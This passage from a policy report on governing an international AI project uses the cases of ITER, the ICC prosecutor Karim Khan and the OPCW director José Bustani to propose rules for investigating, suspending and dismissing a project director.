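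ITER has kept to the new schedule so far. In November 2025, it reported that the project was slightly ahead of plan and had spent less than expected in 2024 and 2025 (ITER, 2025). Workers installed the sixth of the reactor's nine main modules in July 2026, almost six months early (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026). The last European section of the vacuum vessel arrived that autumn (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). Being early is easier when the schedule has just moved back by several years, but ITER had rarely been early even after previous postponements.

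The cost is still rising. In October 2025, the EU's auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, up €4.2 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*). That is about five times the 2006 estimate for building the whole reactor, though the two figures may not cover the same things.

A stronger director also brought new complaints. Claessens, a former employee with a grievance, wrote in his 2020 book that Bigot liked to dismiss people with immediate effect, and that the International Labour Organization's tribunal had ruled against ITER in several cases. In a later report, Claessens (2022) alleged serious mismanagement at ITER. The tribunal's rulings are evidence independent of his account.

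### Whether Motojima or the structure was to blame

There is a good case that Motojima managed ITER badly. People who worked closely with ITER told Science that he insisted on consensus and met every day with a circle of Japanese staff outside the normal management structure. Motojima said he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best people because of their nationality. Iotti replied that Motojima had always had the power to appoint them but had not always been willing to resist political pressure. ITER's managers also stopped staff from questioning the schedule, which no treaty obliged them to do.

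But many of the problems predated Motojima or were outside his control. The 2009 assessment had found some of them under Ikeda, and an Indian team raised many of the same issues in 2011. The EU's agency for ITER, which Motojima did not run, had "cumbersome" decision-making of its own, according to a consultants' study covered in Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013). Even Iotti, who oversaw Motojima's replacement, said that some of the obstacles Motojima faced were outside his control.

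In December 2013 Motojima had also told a meeting in Washington that he wanted the council to give the director "more authority and flexibility" to carry out the reforms (Motojima (2013), *Status Report of the ITER Project*). The council gave that authority to his successor, Bigot, 15 months later. It may have doubted that Motojima would use it well, but nobody can know how he would have managed with it.

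The earlier change of director is the closest thing to a test of whether a new director alone would have been enough in 2015. In 2010 the council replaced Ikeda with Motojima but left the agencies outside the director's control, and three years later Madia's team found that the problems of 2009 persisted. In 2015 the council changed both the director and the director's powers, and decisions became faster. This suggests that a new director without new powers would have failed again.

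It is weak evidence, because several other things changed at about the same time. The director of the EU's agency resigned in November 2014, and Barabaschi took over as acting director four days before Bigot's appointment, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. The council also had a more forceful chair, and the design was nearly finished.

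The structure probably explains most of the delay, since the schedule kept slipping under a director whom nearly everyone considered stronger. Motojima's management probably explains why the council heard so little about the delay from ITER itself. A council can fix the structural problem only by changing the director's powers, but failing to report delays to the council is a good reason to replace the director.

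### What the same delay would mean in an AI project

ITER's change of director took more than 16 months from the assessment to the handover. Most of that time went on finding a successor.

| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors report and the council meets | October to 21 November 2013 | Three to seven weeks |
| Council approves reforms | 21 November 2013 to 13 February 2014 | 12 weeks |
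| Council finds a nominee | February to November 2014 | Nine months |
| Nominee takes office | November 2014 to 5 March 2015 | Between three and four months |

A construction project can survive sixteen months of drift, because the half-built reactor is still there when the new director arrives. But that is more than eleven times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model. An AI project that drifted for that long would probably fall well behind the leading companies, and its members might start putting their best chips and researchers into their own national efforts.

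Bad management could do more harm than losing the project's lead. ITER's managers suppressed an unwelcome schedule, which wasted money. If an AI project's managers suppressed unwelcome safety test results, the project could train and start using several new models before a new director arrived.

The nine governments could easily shorten the early steps. Permanent representatives could discuss an assessment within a week, and the charter could require a vote on every recommendation within a month, so that the council could not ignore an assessment as ITER's council did in 2009. The search for a successor is harder to shorten. Even with a six-month selection and a two-month handover, the criticised director would stay eight more months if the council waited for a successor, as ITER's did.

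The council should therefore decide separately whether the director can stay during the search. A director who is merely slow or indecisive could remain but would need the council's approval for any larger training run. One who has hidden test results should hand over to an acting director at once. Staff and contractors will start to pay less attention to a director whose powers have been restricted, because the director is obviously leaving, but this happens anyway once the chair has announced a search.

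The founders could also avoid ITER's original mistake of having each member supply parts through its own national agency. Governments will want data centres on their own territory and contracts for their own companies, for the same reason that ITER's members wanted to make the magnets. But if each government supplied its share through a national agency, the director might have to negotiate with nine agencies over security standards and how to allocate chips. If governments contributed money instead, they would avoid this problem, but some would then be paying for data centres in other countries and might refuse to join. A reasonable compromise is to let members host data centres while the project owns the machines and employs the people who run them.

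Bigot's "full authority" would be too much power to give the head of an AI project. A director needs the power to settle disputes over construction, purchasing and technical standards, and a reserve fund to pay for those decisions. But giving the director the same power over safety tests or access to the model weights would remove the checks a council most needs when it doubts the director.

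## Investigating a director accused of misconduct

A council can replace a director who manages badly without proving that the director broke a rule. But if staff accuse the director of harassment, fraud or retaliation, someone has to establish whether the accusation is true, and the people who would normally do so work for the director. The inspector may depend on the director for money and staff, and witnesses may need the director to renew their contracts. The director often also decides whether an employee has committed misconduct and what the penalty should be.

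The member states then have to take over, and their procedure has to answer six questions.

| Question | Why it is difficult when the director is the accused |
|---|---|
| Who receives the complaint? | Staff may expect anything they report to get back to the director |
| Who investigates? | Insiders may depend on the director, and outsiders may work under different rules |
| Does the director stay in office meanwhile? | A director who stays can influence witnesses, but automatic suspension would let any accuser remove a director without proof |
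| How strong must the evidence be? | Private acts leave little evidence, but a low standard makes false accusations more effective |
| Who decides? | Member states have political interests, and judges do not have to work with the director afterwards |
| What becomes public? | Secrecy protects the people involved but leaves leaks as the main source of information |

The International Criminal Court (ICC) had to work out several of the answers during the case against its director, the prosecutor Karim Khan.

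### From the first complaint to an outside investigation

The ICC, in The Hague, tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression. Khan, a British barrister, became prosecutor in 2021. The court's council, the Assembly of States Parties, consists of all 125 member states and has an executive committee of 21. The court's internal watchdog reports to the council, not to the prosecutor.

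In May 2024, two staff members told the watchdog that Khan had engaged in sexual misconduct towards a female aide. According to Associated Press' *Judges say ICC prosecutor in sexual misconduct inquiry can potentially resume work*, the watchdog closed its inquiry after five days because the woman did not want to file a formal complaint. She said she feared retaliation. FIDH's *Q&A on the Disciplinary Proceedings involving the ICC Prosecutor* (2026), a guide by six human-rights and victims' groups, adds that she would neither confirm nor deny what her colleagues had reported.

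One reasonable argument for respecting such a wish is that an investigation could expose someone who had not asked for one. But waiting for a formal complaint works badly when the accused is the complainant's superior. Just Security's *The Court That Removed Its Own Prosecutor*, an article defending Norway's vote to remove Khan, describes a confidential staff survey from February 2025. Most staff who had experienced harassment or abuse of authority blamed someone more senior, and most had not reported it, mainly for fear of retaliation. None of those who reported it saw disciplinary action follow.

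Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the court, argues that the watchdog's mandate allowed it to investigate without a formal complaint. In 2018 the association of lawyers who practise at the ICC, whose president was then Khan, warned that nobody had written this mandate into the court's internal rules, so anyone under investigation might challenge it. Laucci suspects that the watchdog feared such a challenge, but has no direct evidence.

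The allegations became public in October 2024. Khan denied them and asked the watchdog to investigate. The watchdog told the council's executive committee that it would not object to an outside investigation, partly because people might see a conflict of interest. On 11 November the council's president announced that she was seeking an outside investigation "to ensure a fully independent, impartial and fair process", as the Assembly of States Parties put it. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services, which normally investigates UN staff, took on the investigation.

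Khan at first refused to step aside, as Associated Press' *ICC chief prosecutor won’t step down during probe into misconduct accusations* reported. For the next six months, he ran the office where the complainant and several likely witnesses worked. He took leave on 18 May 2025, and his two deputies took over.

The UN investigators' report included an accusation that Khan, before he went on leave, had retaliated against two employees who supported the woman. The executive committee did not uphold the retaliation allegations, according to *President of ICC oversight body confirms no finding of retaliation by Khan* (Asem, 2026). If Khan had handed over to his deputies as soon as the misconduct allegations reached the council, the staff would have had less to fear, and he would have been less exposed to accusations of retaliation.

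### The investigators, the judges and the vote

The council's leaders received the UN report in December 2025. It ran to about 150 pages, with more than 5,000 pages of evidence. According to Associated Press, which saw a copy, the report found evidence of "nonconsensual sexual contact" in Khan's office, at his home and on work trips. Khan denies this, and also denies having a consensual relationship with the woman.

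The report then went to three outside judges, whom the executive committee had appointed to advise it on whether the facts amounted to misconduct under the court's rules. ABILA (2026), a committee of American international lawyers, noted that the executive committee did not publish its criteria for choosing them. In March 2026 the judges advised unanimously that the findings did not establish misconduct or a breach of duty. They had applied the standard of proof used in criminal trials, "beyond reasonable doubt".

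Laucci explains that UN investigators look for reasonable grounds to believe that misconduct occurred, and that the UN's own tribunal then requires "clear and convincing" evidence that misconduct is highly probable. But the ICC's staff disputes go to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the judges applied a much stricter test than the one the investigators had been trying to meet.

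FIDH objects that the judges should not have applied any standard of proof, because their task was to classify the facts, not to establish them. But the judges complained that the investigators, who had heard the witnesses, had not indicated which ones they believed or resolved contradictions between their accounts. The judges could not resolve these contradictions themselves, because they had only the written record.

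The judges' advice was not binding. On 1 April the executive committee voted 15 to four, with two abstentions, to continue the case. After written submissions from Khan and the complainant, it suspended Khan on full pay on 8 June and referred the case to the whole council. Reuters' *International Criminal Court members dismiss prosecutor Khan, insiders say* (2026) reported that the committee had found an inappropriate sexual relationship with a junior lawyer. The committee published no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how it dealt with the gaps the judges had identified.

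Lawyers disagree about whether the committee was allowed to do this. The council had adopted new disciplinary rules in December 2025, while the case was under way. Laucci argues that the new rules let the committee depart from the judges' advice only if the judges had found some misconduct. FIDH points to another of the new rules, which lets the committee recommend removal even if the judges found no misconduct. Laucci accepts that two of the rules conflict, but argues that a higher-ranking set of rules supports his reading.

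Karnavas's *The ICC at an Inflection Point* quotes a warning from Khan's lead counsel, Sareta Ashraph, that setting aside the judges' analysis would raise the question of whether the process rested on law or on power. Just Security compares the procedure to an impeachment, in which the body that appoints an official must also be able to remove them, and decides whether they are fit for office, not whether they are guilty of a crime. This fairly describes the council's role, but the council's announced finding that Khan had committed serious misconduct concerned what he did as well as his fitness for office.

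The council met in New York on 24 July 2026. A motion by Sierra Leone that would have made removal harder failed, according to NPR's *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026). In a secret ballot under Article 46 of the Rome Statute, 82 states then voted to remove the prosecutor, Karim Khan. JusticeInfo's *ICC removes its prosecutor* reported that 13 voted against and 15 abstained. The remaining 15 did not vote. Khan was the first ICC prosecutor to be removed this way.

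Removing Khan required a majority of all ICC members, or 63 votes. If the ICC had required two thirds of all members, as CERN does, removal would have needed 84 votes and fallen two short.

The council's president listed what the states had besides the judges' advice: the UN report, its underlying evidence and the submissions from both sides (United Nations, *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official*). The organisers reportedly chose to meet in New York because all 125 members have diplomats there. But Khan could not address the meeting in person, because US sanctions kept him out of the country.

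Khan intends to challenge his removal, according to ABC News' *The ICC looks ahead after the ouster of its chief prosecutor* (2026). The Rome Statute provides no appeal. The labour tribunal has heard employment complaints from ICC judges, but has never decided whether a removed prosecutor can bring one. Before the vote, Abdul Koroma, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, thought an appeal to the tribunal would have a considerable chance of success, according to an article republished by the Lemkin Institute.

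### The dispute over political motives

On 20 May 2024, 17 days after the first report reached the watchdog, Khan applied for arrest warrants against Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's defence minister and leaders of Hamas. The court's judges issued the warrants for the two Israelis that November. The United States imposed sanctions on Khan in 2025 and had sanctioned a dozen other ICC staff by July 2026. Some of those sanctioned lost their bank accounts and US visas.

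Khan's lawyers say he is the victim of an orchestrated campaign to punish him for the warrants. Israel's ambassador to the UN accuses Khan of seeking the warrants to distract from the allegations. The complaint came before Khan applied for the warrants, so it cannot have been a response to the application, although his office was already investigating the war. The ambassador's claim is harder to believe because the court's investigation in Palestine dates from 2021, before Khan took office, and because independent judges approved the warrants.

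FIDH says no public evidence shows that the staff who complained were part of a plot. FIDH also cites press reports that private intelligence firms in London spent months collecting information on the complainant, her family and ICC officials, looking for links to Israel, and found none. Dutch police are investigating. That kind of attention would probably deter other employees from making complaints.

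The member states' political motives are harder to judge. Middle East Eye reported that the states that voted in April to set aside the judges' opinion were mostly Western and European. Just Security replies that the final majority of 82 was too broad to be a regional bloc. The two largest regional groups, Africa and Latin America with the Caribbean, together have only 61 members, so the votes came from at least three regions. That rules out a purely Western vote, but states from different regions could still have had political motives, and the ballot was secret.

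Palestine's ambassador to the Netherlands, whose government had the most to lose if the warrants failed, said the vote was not a proxy for any case before the court. The warrants remain in force because only judges can withdraw them.

About a week before the vote, the United States announced a campaign to dismantle the court. Removing Khan could look like giving in to American pressure, while keeping him would have let the court's opponents say that it protected its own officials. No procedure could have removed that pressure, but a clear ruling on the facts by people who had heard the witnesses would have made it harder for either side to attribute the result to politics.

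### Why the case took so long

Khan lost his post 21 months after the allegations became public and almost 27 months after the watchdog first received them.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First report to the announcement of an outside investigation | 3 May to 11 November 2024 | Six months |
| UN investigation | 11 November 2024 to 11 December 2025 | 13 months |
| Judges' advice | 11 December 2025 to 9 March 2026 | Three months |
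| Executive committee's assessment | 9 March to 8 June 2026 | Three months |
| Referral to the council's vote | 8 June to 24 July 2026 | Six and a half weeks |

The UN investigation took almost half the total time. Jimenez, a scholar of ICC governance, wrote that it ran far behind schedule and that nobody explained why. Because UN investigators do not apply the ICC's definitions of misconduct, the court then needed judges to interpret the report. The judges had 30 days but received several extensions because of the volume of evidence, according to Middle East Eye. The executive committee took three months, following a timetable of 30 days for a preliminary view, 30 for Khan's reply and 30 for a decision.

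Much of this delay was avoidable. Independent experts reviewing the court in 2020 recommended a panel to handle complaints against elected officials, but the council did not adopt rules for one until December 2025, six days before the UN report arrived. Jimenez describes a series of improvised steps, each making up for a weakness in the one before. He also notes that Khan's lawyers asked three of the committee's leading members to withdraw for bias, and that the committee apparently refused without publishing its reasons. A standing rule on such requests would have been easier to defend than a decision by the people concerned.

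### Seven other directors

At least seven other heads of international organisations have faced a well-known investigation since 2004. The table groups them by outcome and adds Khan for comparison. The directors accused of personal wrongdoing denied it.

| Outcome | Director | Allegation | Investigator | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | Akinwumi Adesina, African Development Bank, 2020 | Favouritism in appointments and contracts | The board's ethics committee, then an outside panel | About six months |
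| Cleared | Kristalina Georgieva, International Monetary Fund (IMF), 2021 | Pressing staff to raise China's place in a business ranking, in an earlier job at the World Bank | A law firm for the World Bank, then the IMF's board | Under four weeks from the law firm's report |
| Resigned | Ruud Lubbers, UN refugee agency (UNHCR), 2004–05 | Sexual harassment | UN internal investigators | Nine to ten months |
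| Resigned | Paul Wolfowitz, World Bank, 2007 | Arranging a pay rise for his partner | A group of board members | About six weeks |
| Resigned | Michel Sidibé, UN AIDS programme (UNAIDS), 2018–19 | Failing to deal with harassment in the organisation | An outside expert panel | About five months to the report, and five more until he left |
| Served out his term | Francis Gurry, World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), 2014–16 | Improper influence on a contract, and a role in secretly testing staff DNA | UN internal investigators | About two and a half years |
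| Dismissed | Mauricio Claver-Carone, Inter-American Development Bank, 2022 | A relationship with a subordinate whose pay he had raised | A law firm | About six months |
| Dismissed | Karim Khan, ICC, 2024–26 | Sexual misconduct | UN internal investigators, then a panel of judges and the member states | Almost 27 months |

The four cases at the development banks and the IMF all ended within about six months. These organisations' boards work permanently at headquarters, so their members could hire investigators and consider the results without waiting for the next meeting. The cases also tended to depend on pay records, contracts and emails, which are easier to check than what two people did in private. It is hard to say whether the permanent boards or the type of evidence mattered more.

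Closing a misconduct case may not settle it. In 2004 UN investigators upheld the complaint against Lubbers, but Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, decided that the evidence could not sustain it and took no action. A newspaper obtained the investigators' report in February 2005, and Lubbers resigned within days. A review by a credible outsider can help an innocent director as well as an accuser. After the United States rejected the initial decision to clear Adesina and demanded an independent review, a panel led by Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, supported the decision. The bank's members re-elected him a month later.

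These cases are a biased sample of accusations against directors. The complaint against Khan would probably have stayed secret if the press had not learned of it five months after the watchdog closed it, and nobody can count the other complaints that were closed without becoming public. Outsiders also cannot tell a director who leaves quietly under an agreement from one who simply retires early. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent accusations that were serious, disputed or politically useful to somebody, and they cannot show how often accusations are true or how often councils act on them.

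### A procedure for an AI project

The nine governments should choose an outside investigator before anyone makes a complaint against the director. The project's own inspector could handle complaints against other staff, but would have to work with the director again if a complaint against the director failed. An investigator from another organisation, like the one the ICC used, may bring rules that don't suit the project. A law firm can start quickly, and OpenAI's board hired one after its failed dismissal of Sam Altman, but the firm may want more work from whoever is paying. A retired judge with a small staff, a fixed term and a budget that the director cannot control would be better. Most of this team could do other work until a complaint arrived.

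Investigators would need security clearances in advance. The director might be accused of suppressing test results or giving one government secret access to a model, and an investigator could not examine either claim while waiting months for clearance. Since AI can fabricate convincing messages and recordings, the best way to check evidence from the director or the accusers may be to compare it with the inspector's copy of the project's logs.

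Anyone who receives a complaint about the director should have to pass it to the investigator within two days. The investigator, not the complainant, should then decide whether to open a case. Nobody should have to testify against their will, but evidence from colleagues, travel records and messages may be enough without testimony from the person most affected. Taking some control away from victims is a real drawback, but a system that left the decision to them would work only for people willing to accuse their own boss in writing.

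Fixed deadlines would have prevented most of the delay in the Khan case. They could total just under five months: two weeks for a first assessment, 90 days for the investigation, 30 days for a hearing and two weeks for the council's decision. Some cases will need longer, so the judges at the hearing could grant one extension. Missing a deadline should not end the case, because a guilty director would then gain by obstructing the process.

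A complaint alone should not be enough to suspend the director for those five months. At the investigator's request, a panel of three outside judges could decide within a few days whether the director might interfere with witnesses or misuse the project's systems. They can do this without deciding whether the director is guilty. In a mild case, they could remove only the director's authority over the witnesses and access to the evidence. In a serious case, they could suspend the director on full pay for 60 days at a time.

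The same judges should hear the witnesses, including the director, and rule on the facts. "Clear and convincing" evidence seems the right standard, because proof beyond reasonable doubt would leave in office many directors who had probably abused their staff, while a balance of probabilities would make a false accusation too dangerous. The charter should state the standard so that the investigator, the judges and any appeal tribunal apply the same one. The council would then decide whether the proven conduct justified dismissal, but it could not replace the judges' findings with its own.

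This division is also the main protection against politically motivated complaints. If the director refused a government early access to a model, that government might encourage a complaint and could then vote on the result. If judges have to find the facts first, a hostile government needs evidence as well as votes. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human-rights group, argued in Khan's case that the evidence threshold should stay high to guard against such complaints, and objected to making new rules during the process. Governments should be allowed to rely on intelligence only if they show it to the judges and to the director's security-cleared lawyer.

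Knowingly making a false complaint should be misconduct, but failing to prove an honest one should not, or few people would complain. The judges could require the complainant and the director to disclose any help from a government or a company. The judges should know about such help when they assess the evidence, although it would not make a complaint false.

The council should announce the investigation, who is conducting it and when it should end, and later publish the judges' reasons with the witnesses' names and any secrets removed. Every member state should receive the full record before it votes. In the months after the UN report on Khan arrived, states outside the executive committee had only a summary, while newspapers were quoting from leaked copies. The hearing and the vote should take place somewhere the director can lawfully enter, or by secure video link if no such place is available.

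## Writing the removal clause

Once judges have established what a director did, the council needs a legal power to dismiss that person. Several well-known international organisations have no written rule for dismissing a director. In 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) dismissed theirs anyway, and a tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

### What existing charters provide

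Article VI of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) lets the council appoint a director by a two-thirds majority of all member states and "by the same majority, dismiss him". The European Space Agency (ESA) has almost identical wording, which the Japanese space agency, JAXA, reproduces in *Article XII*. Neither text requires a reason or a hearing, so both allow removal at will, meaning dismissal by the required vote alone.

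The ICC's Rome Statute allows removal only for cause, meaning on stated grounds. Under Article 46, members can remove the prosecutor for serious misconduct, a serious breach of duty or inability to do the job. The prosecutor has a right to present evidence and arguments. When the members removed Karim Khan in July 2026, they cited misconduct and breach of duty, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

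| Charter | Who appoints the director | Rule on dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| CERN, Article VI | Council, by two thirds of all members | Same majority, no ground needed |
| ESA, Article XII | Council, by two thirds of all members | Same majority, no ground needed |
| Rome Statute, Articles 42 and 46 | Members, by a majority of all members | Same majority, on stated grounds |
| UN Charter, Article 97 | General Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation | None |
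| IAEA statute, Article VII | Board, with the approval of all members | None |
| WHO constitution, Article 31 | Assembly, on the Executive Board's nomination | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VIII | Conference of all members, on the Executive Council's recommendation | None |

The relevant article in *Chapter XV* of the UN Charter covers only the Secretary-General's appointment and role. An official UN record of practice under that article has headings for length of term, continuation in office and resignation, but none for dismissal.

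Some of these charters arguably allow dismissal. The IAEA's statute puts the director under the board's authority and control, and a government could claim that control includes dismissal. WHO's constitution lets the Assembly set the terms of the appointment, so it could write a dismissal clause into the director's contract without amending the constitution.

Adding a missing rule to the charter itself is much harder. An amendment to CERN's convention, for example, needs written acceptance from every member state. If an AI project had the same amendment rule and no dismissal clause, a single government that supported the director could prevent the others from adding one.

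### The campaign against José Bustani

The OPCW, in The Hague, checks that states destroy their chemical weapons and do not make new ones. Its first director was José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat who took office in 1997. In May 2000, a year early, the members renewed his appointment by acclamation for a second term ending in May 2005.

By early 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, wanted Bustani to leave. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) describes the campaign. On 28 February Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, wrote a letter calling for a change in management style. A week later the State Department gave all members a list of 30 complaints. It also publicly accused Bustani of financial mismanagement, demoralising the staff and "ill-considered initiatives". Bustani said Washington had also asked Brazil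 to get him to resign and take another post. The United States reportedly threatened to withhold its contribution if he stayed.

Bustani gave other reasons for the campaign. He had insisted that inspectors get the same access in every country, including the United States, and he had tried to persuade Iraq to join the convention. A State Department official called the Iraq explanation "silly".

Outside observers disagreed about the complaints. Douglas Scott, who led a Canadian disarmament group, found no legal grounds for dismissal in any of the 30 complaints. He traced about a quarter of them to a shortage of money that was largely the United States' fault. Trevor Findlay, who headed a research centre on verification in London, agreed that the United States had been clumsy and had not paid its dues, but he thought the OPCW's management and transparency left "a lot to be desired". Bustani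 may have been both a poor manager and the target of a political campaign, and a good removal procedure has to work in such a case.

In March the United States made a first attempt to remove Bustani, asking the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to call on him to resign by the end of the month. The motion failed, with 17 members supporting it, five opposing it and 18 abstaining. The State Department said the vote had shown that he could no longer lead, but Bustani refused to resign.

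The United States then obtained a special session of the full conference with the support of a third of the member states. On 22 April 2002 the conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions, according to the Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*.

Stanič (2004) explains in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232* that the two bodies count votes differently. The Executive Council needs two thirds of all its members for an important decision. The conference needs only two thirds of the members present and voting, so abstentions do not count. If each body had used the other's rule, both results would have been the opposite.

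| Vote | In favour | Needed under the body's own rule | Needed under the other body's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Council, 41 members | 17 | 28 | 15 |
| Conference, 145 members | 48 | 37 | 97 |

The votes of a third of the members were therefore enough to remove Bustani. His special assistant had said two weeks earlier that dismissal would require two thirds of all members, while other reports gave the lower threshold. Several states regained their right to vote by paying overdue contributions in the days or hours before the session. Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had offered to cover some of these debts, but a US official denied it.

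### What the tribunal decided

Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's tribunal in July 2002. The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not hear the case because a director is not a staff member and the dismissal was a political decision. The judges rejected both arguments. In their view, ending an international official's term early is an administrative decision even when the reasons are political, and a vote by the organisation's highest body does not exempt it from review.

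The two sides also disagreed about what the missing rule meant. Bustani argued that the conference had only the powers the convention gave it, which included appointing a director and renewing the appointment but not dismissing one. He concluded that the drafters wanted directors to finish their terms unless they committed a crime or something close to one. The OPCW argued that the convention did give the conference the power to dismiss him, and that members' loss of confidence was an exceptional circumstance because it endangered the organisation.

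The Administrative Tribunal ruled for Bustani in July 2003, but it did not accept his whole argument. It agreed that the conference had wide powers over the organisation and had properly convened the special session. It objected to how the conference had used those powers. The conference gave only "lack of confidence" as its reason for removing him, which the judges found extremely vague.

The judges reasoned that a fixed term helps protect a director's independence. If the body that appoints a director could end the term in its "unfettered discretion", directors would be vulnerable to pressure and to political change. The judges did not rule out dismissal for grave misconduct, but said the director must first be able to present a defence to an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the American complaints and spoken to the conference, but no such body had examined the complaints.

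A council without a dismissal rule can therefore probably remove a director for grave misconduct after a fair hearing, but it takes a serious legal risk if it removes one only because members have lost confidence. Even this is uncertain because, as *Casenote: The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* points out, a director is an employee but also has a second role in the organisation. An employment tribunal can decide what the organisation owes a dismissed employee, but it is less clear that it can tell member states who must lead the organisation.

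### Why Bustani won and did not return

The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his pay up to May 2005, minus whatever he had received on leaving. It added €50,000 for the injury to him personally and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for that injury and had promised to give it to the OPCW's aid programme for developing countries.

Bustani had not asked for his job back, and returning would have been very difficult. Almost 15 months had passed since the vote, and by his own account the members had found a replacement in two months. Reinstating him would have meant removing a successor who had done nothing wrong. He would also have had less than two years of his term left, and would have needed money and cooperation from governments that had voted him out.

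The United States therefore got the new director it wanted, even though the dismissal was unlawful. The OPCW had to pay the compensation, so the cost fell on all its members, including those that had voted to keep him. Compensation of about three years' pay for one official is unlikely to deter a government willing to withhold a fifth of an organisation's budget.

Governments can also force a director out without a vote. Trygve Lie offered his resignation as UN Secretary-General in November 1952 after losing the support of the Security Council's permanent members. These governments then spent five months arguing about a successor (Donaldson, 2023, *The appointment of the UN Secretary-General and other executive heads*). Lie stayed in office with little authority, and in January 1953, under pressure from Washington, he let the Federal Bureau of Investigation into the UN building to investigate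 American staff. Having no dismissal rule did not protect his independence, and a clear vote against him might have harmed the UN less than the five-month delay did.

### Removal for cause or at will

A clause like CERN's would have settled whether the OPCW's members could dismiss Bustani at all. The tribunal seems to give considerable weight to a written power to dismiss. In 2021 a new WTO director ended the appointments of several deputies early, and some of them complained to the same tribunal. According to TWN, the judges found that the WTO had ended the appointments in the interest of its needs, as its staff regulations permitted. But that case concerned deputies, and the tribunal's reasoning in Bustani's case applies to any unlimited power to dismiss the head of an organisation. A director dismissed under CERN's clause without a reason or a hearing could still make a plausible complaint.

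Removal for cause gives a director more protection. An AI project's director will sometimes have to refuse a government early access to a model, or tell all nine governments that a model they have paid for is unsafe to release. Both are easier if the council can dismiss the director only for something a judge would recognise as wrong.

A director can be dangerous without breaking any rule. Suppose a director keeps proposing training runs that the project's outside experts consider reckless, but always follows the approval procedure and defends each proposal honestly. This is bad judgement rather than misconduct, so if the charter allowed removal only for cause, the council would have to keep the director or present a disagreement about risk as a disciplinary offence. Governments that wanted the director to leave would then search old emails and expense claims for grounds to dismiss them.

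Slow or indecisive management raises the same problem. ITER's members solved it by negotiating an early handover, but this requires the director's consent and can take many months.

The charter should therefore allow removal both for misconduct and at will, but make removal at will harder. If judges find that the director committed serious misconduct, a simple majority of five states should be enough for removal, because four governments should not be able to keep someone in office who has abused staff or hidden test results. Dismissing the director for loss of confidence should take six votes, the same number as appointing one.

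The extra vote matters because a new director may start with only six supporters. If five votes could dismiss the director without proof of misconduct, the three governments that had opposed the appointment would need to win over only two others, instead of three under a six-vote rule. A five-vote rule would also let governments dismiss a director they could not replace, since appointing a successor takes six votes. That risk remains in misconduct cases, but a period under an acting director is better than keeping a proven wrongdoer in charge.

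One danger of having two removal routes is that a government that loses a vote in one body can try again in the other. The United States lost in the Executive Council and won in the full conference a month later. The charter should bar another vote on the same facts for six months.

### Votes in a council of nine

Dismissing the director, like appointing one, should require two thirds of all nine members, or six votes, so any four members can block it. If the founders counted only the members voting, three governments could dismiss the director when one voted against and five abstained, which is close to what happened to Bustani.

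Some founders may want to exclude the director's home state from the vote because they expect it to protect its own citizen. That leaves eight voters, and two thirds of eight is 5⅓, so dismissal still takes six votes. The table shows how many of the other eight governments would have to support dismissal under each rule.

| Rule | If the home state defends the director | If the home state wants the director dismissed |
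|---|---|---|
| Six of nine, home state votes | 6 | 5 |
| Six of eight, home state excluded | 6 | 6 |
| Five of nine, home state votes | 5 | 4 |
| Five of eight, home state excluded | 5 | 5 |

Excluding the home state therefore matters only if the director's own government turns hostile, because that government then needs one more ally to dismiss the director. If the government is loyal, three other states can still prevent dismissal for loss of confidence, just as they could with its help.

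This gives the director a little protection against pressure from home. But the home government might have honest reasons for wanting a dismissal, such as intelligence that a rival state had recruited the director. It could still show its evidence to the judges and try to persuade the other governments.

### Dismissal with weighted votes

Under MacAskill's proposal, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and between 52% and 78% of the votes, depending on who owned the rest. It could therefore both dismiss a director against the other shareholders' wishes and block them from dismissing one.

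| Votes needed for dismissal | Can the United States dismiss alone? | Can it shield the director alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of the weighted votes | Yes | Yes |
| Two thirds of the weighted votes | Only if it holds at least two thirds | Yes |
| Two thirds of the weighted votes, and six of the nine founders | No | Yes |
| Six of the nine founders, with one vote each | No | No |

If removal requires the support of six founders as well as two thirds of the weighted votes, the United States cannot dismiss a director alone. But its veto would still let it keep a director in office against the wishes of all eight other governments, so the director would have little to fear from them.

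Excluding the home state would have a much larger effect here than in a council with equal votes. Suppose the director is American and the United States cannot vote. The other eight founders would hold 15% of the equity, and countries that joined later could hold up to 33%. If the later members held the full 33% with voting rights, they would have almost 69% of the eligible votes (33 of 48 points). They could then dismiss the director under a two-thirds rule even if all nine founders objected.

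It would be better to give each founder one vote on dismissals than to use weighted votes. The United States would object, since it would be paying for more than half of the project. The other founders could offer to let it keep a veto over appointments, so that governments that dismissed a director could not install their own candidate without American consent. In return, the United States would give up the power to protect a director whom most of its closest partners no longer trusted.

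### Hearings, appeals and emergency suspension

Dismissing the director before holding a hearing is faster, but by the time of the hearing the council has little reason to listen, and a successor may already be in place. In misconduct cases, the judges who establish the facts would hear the director before the council votes.

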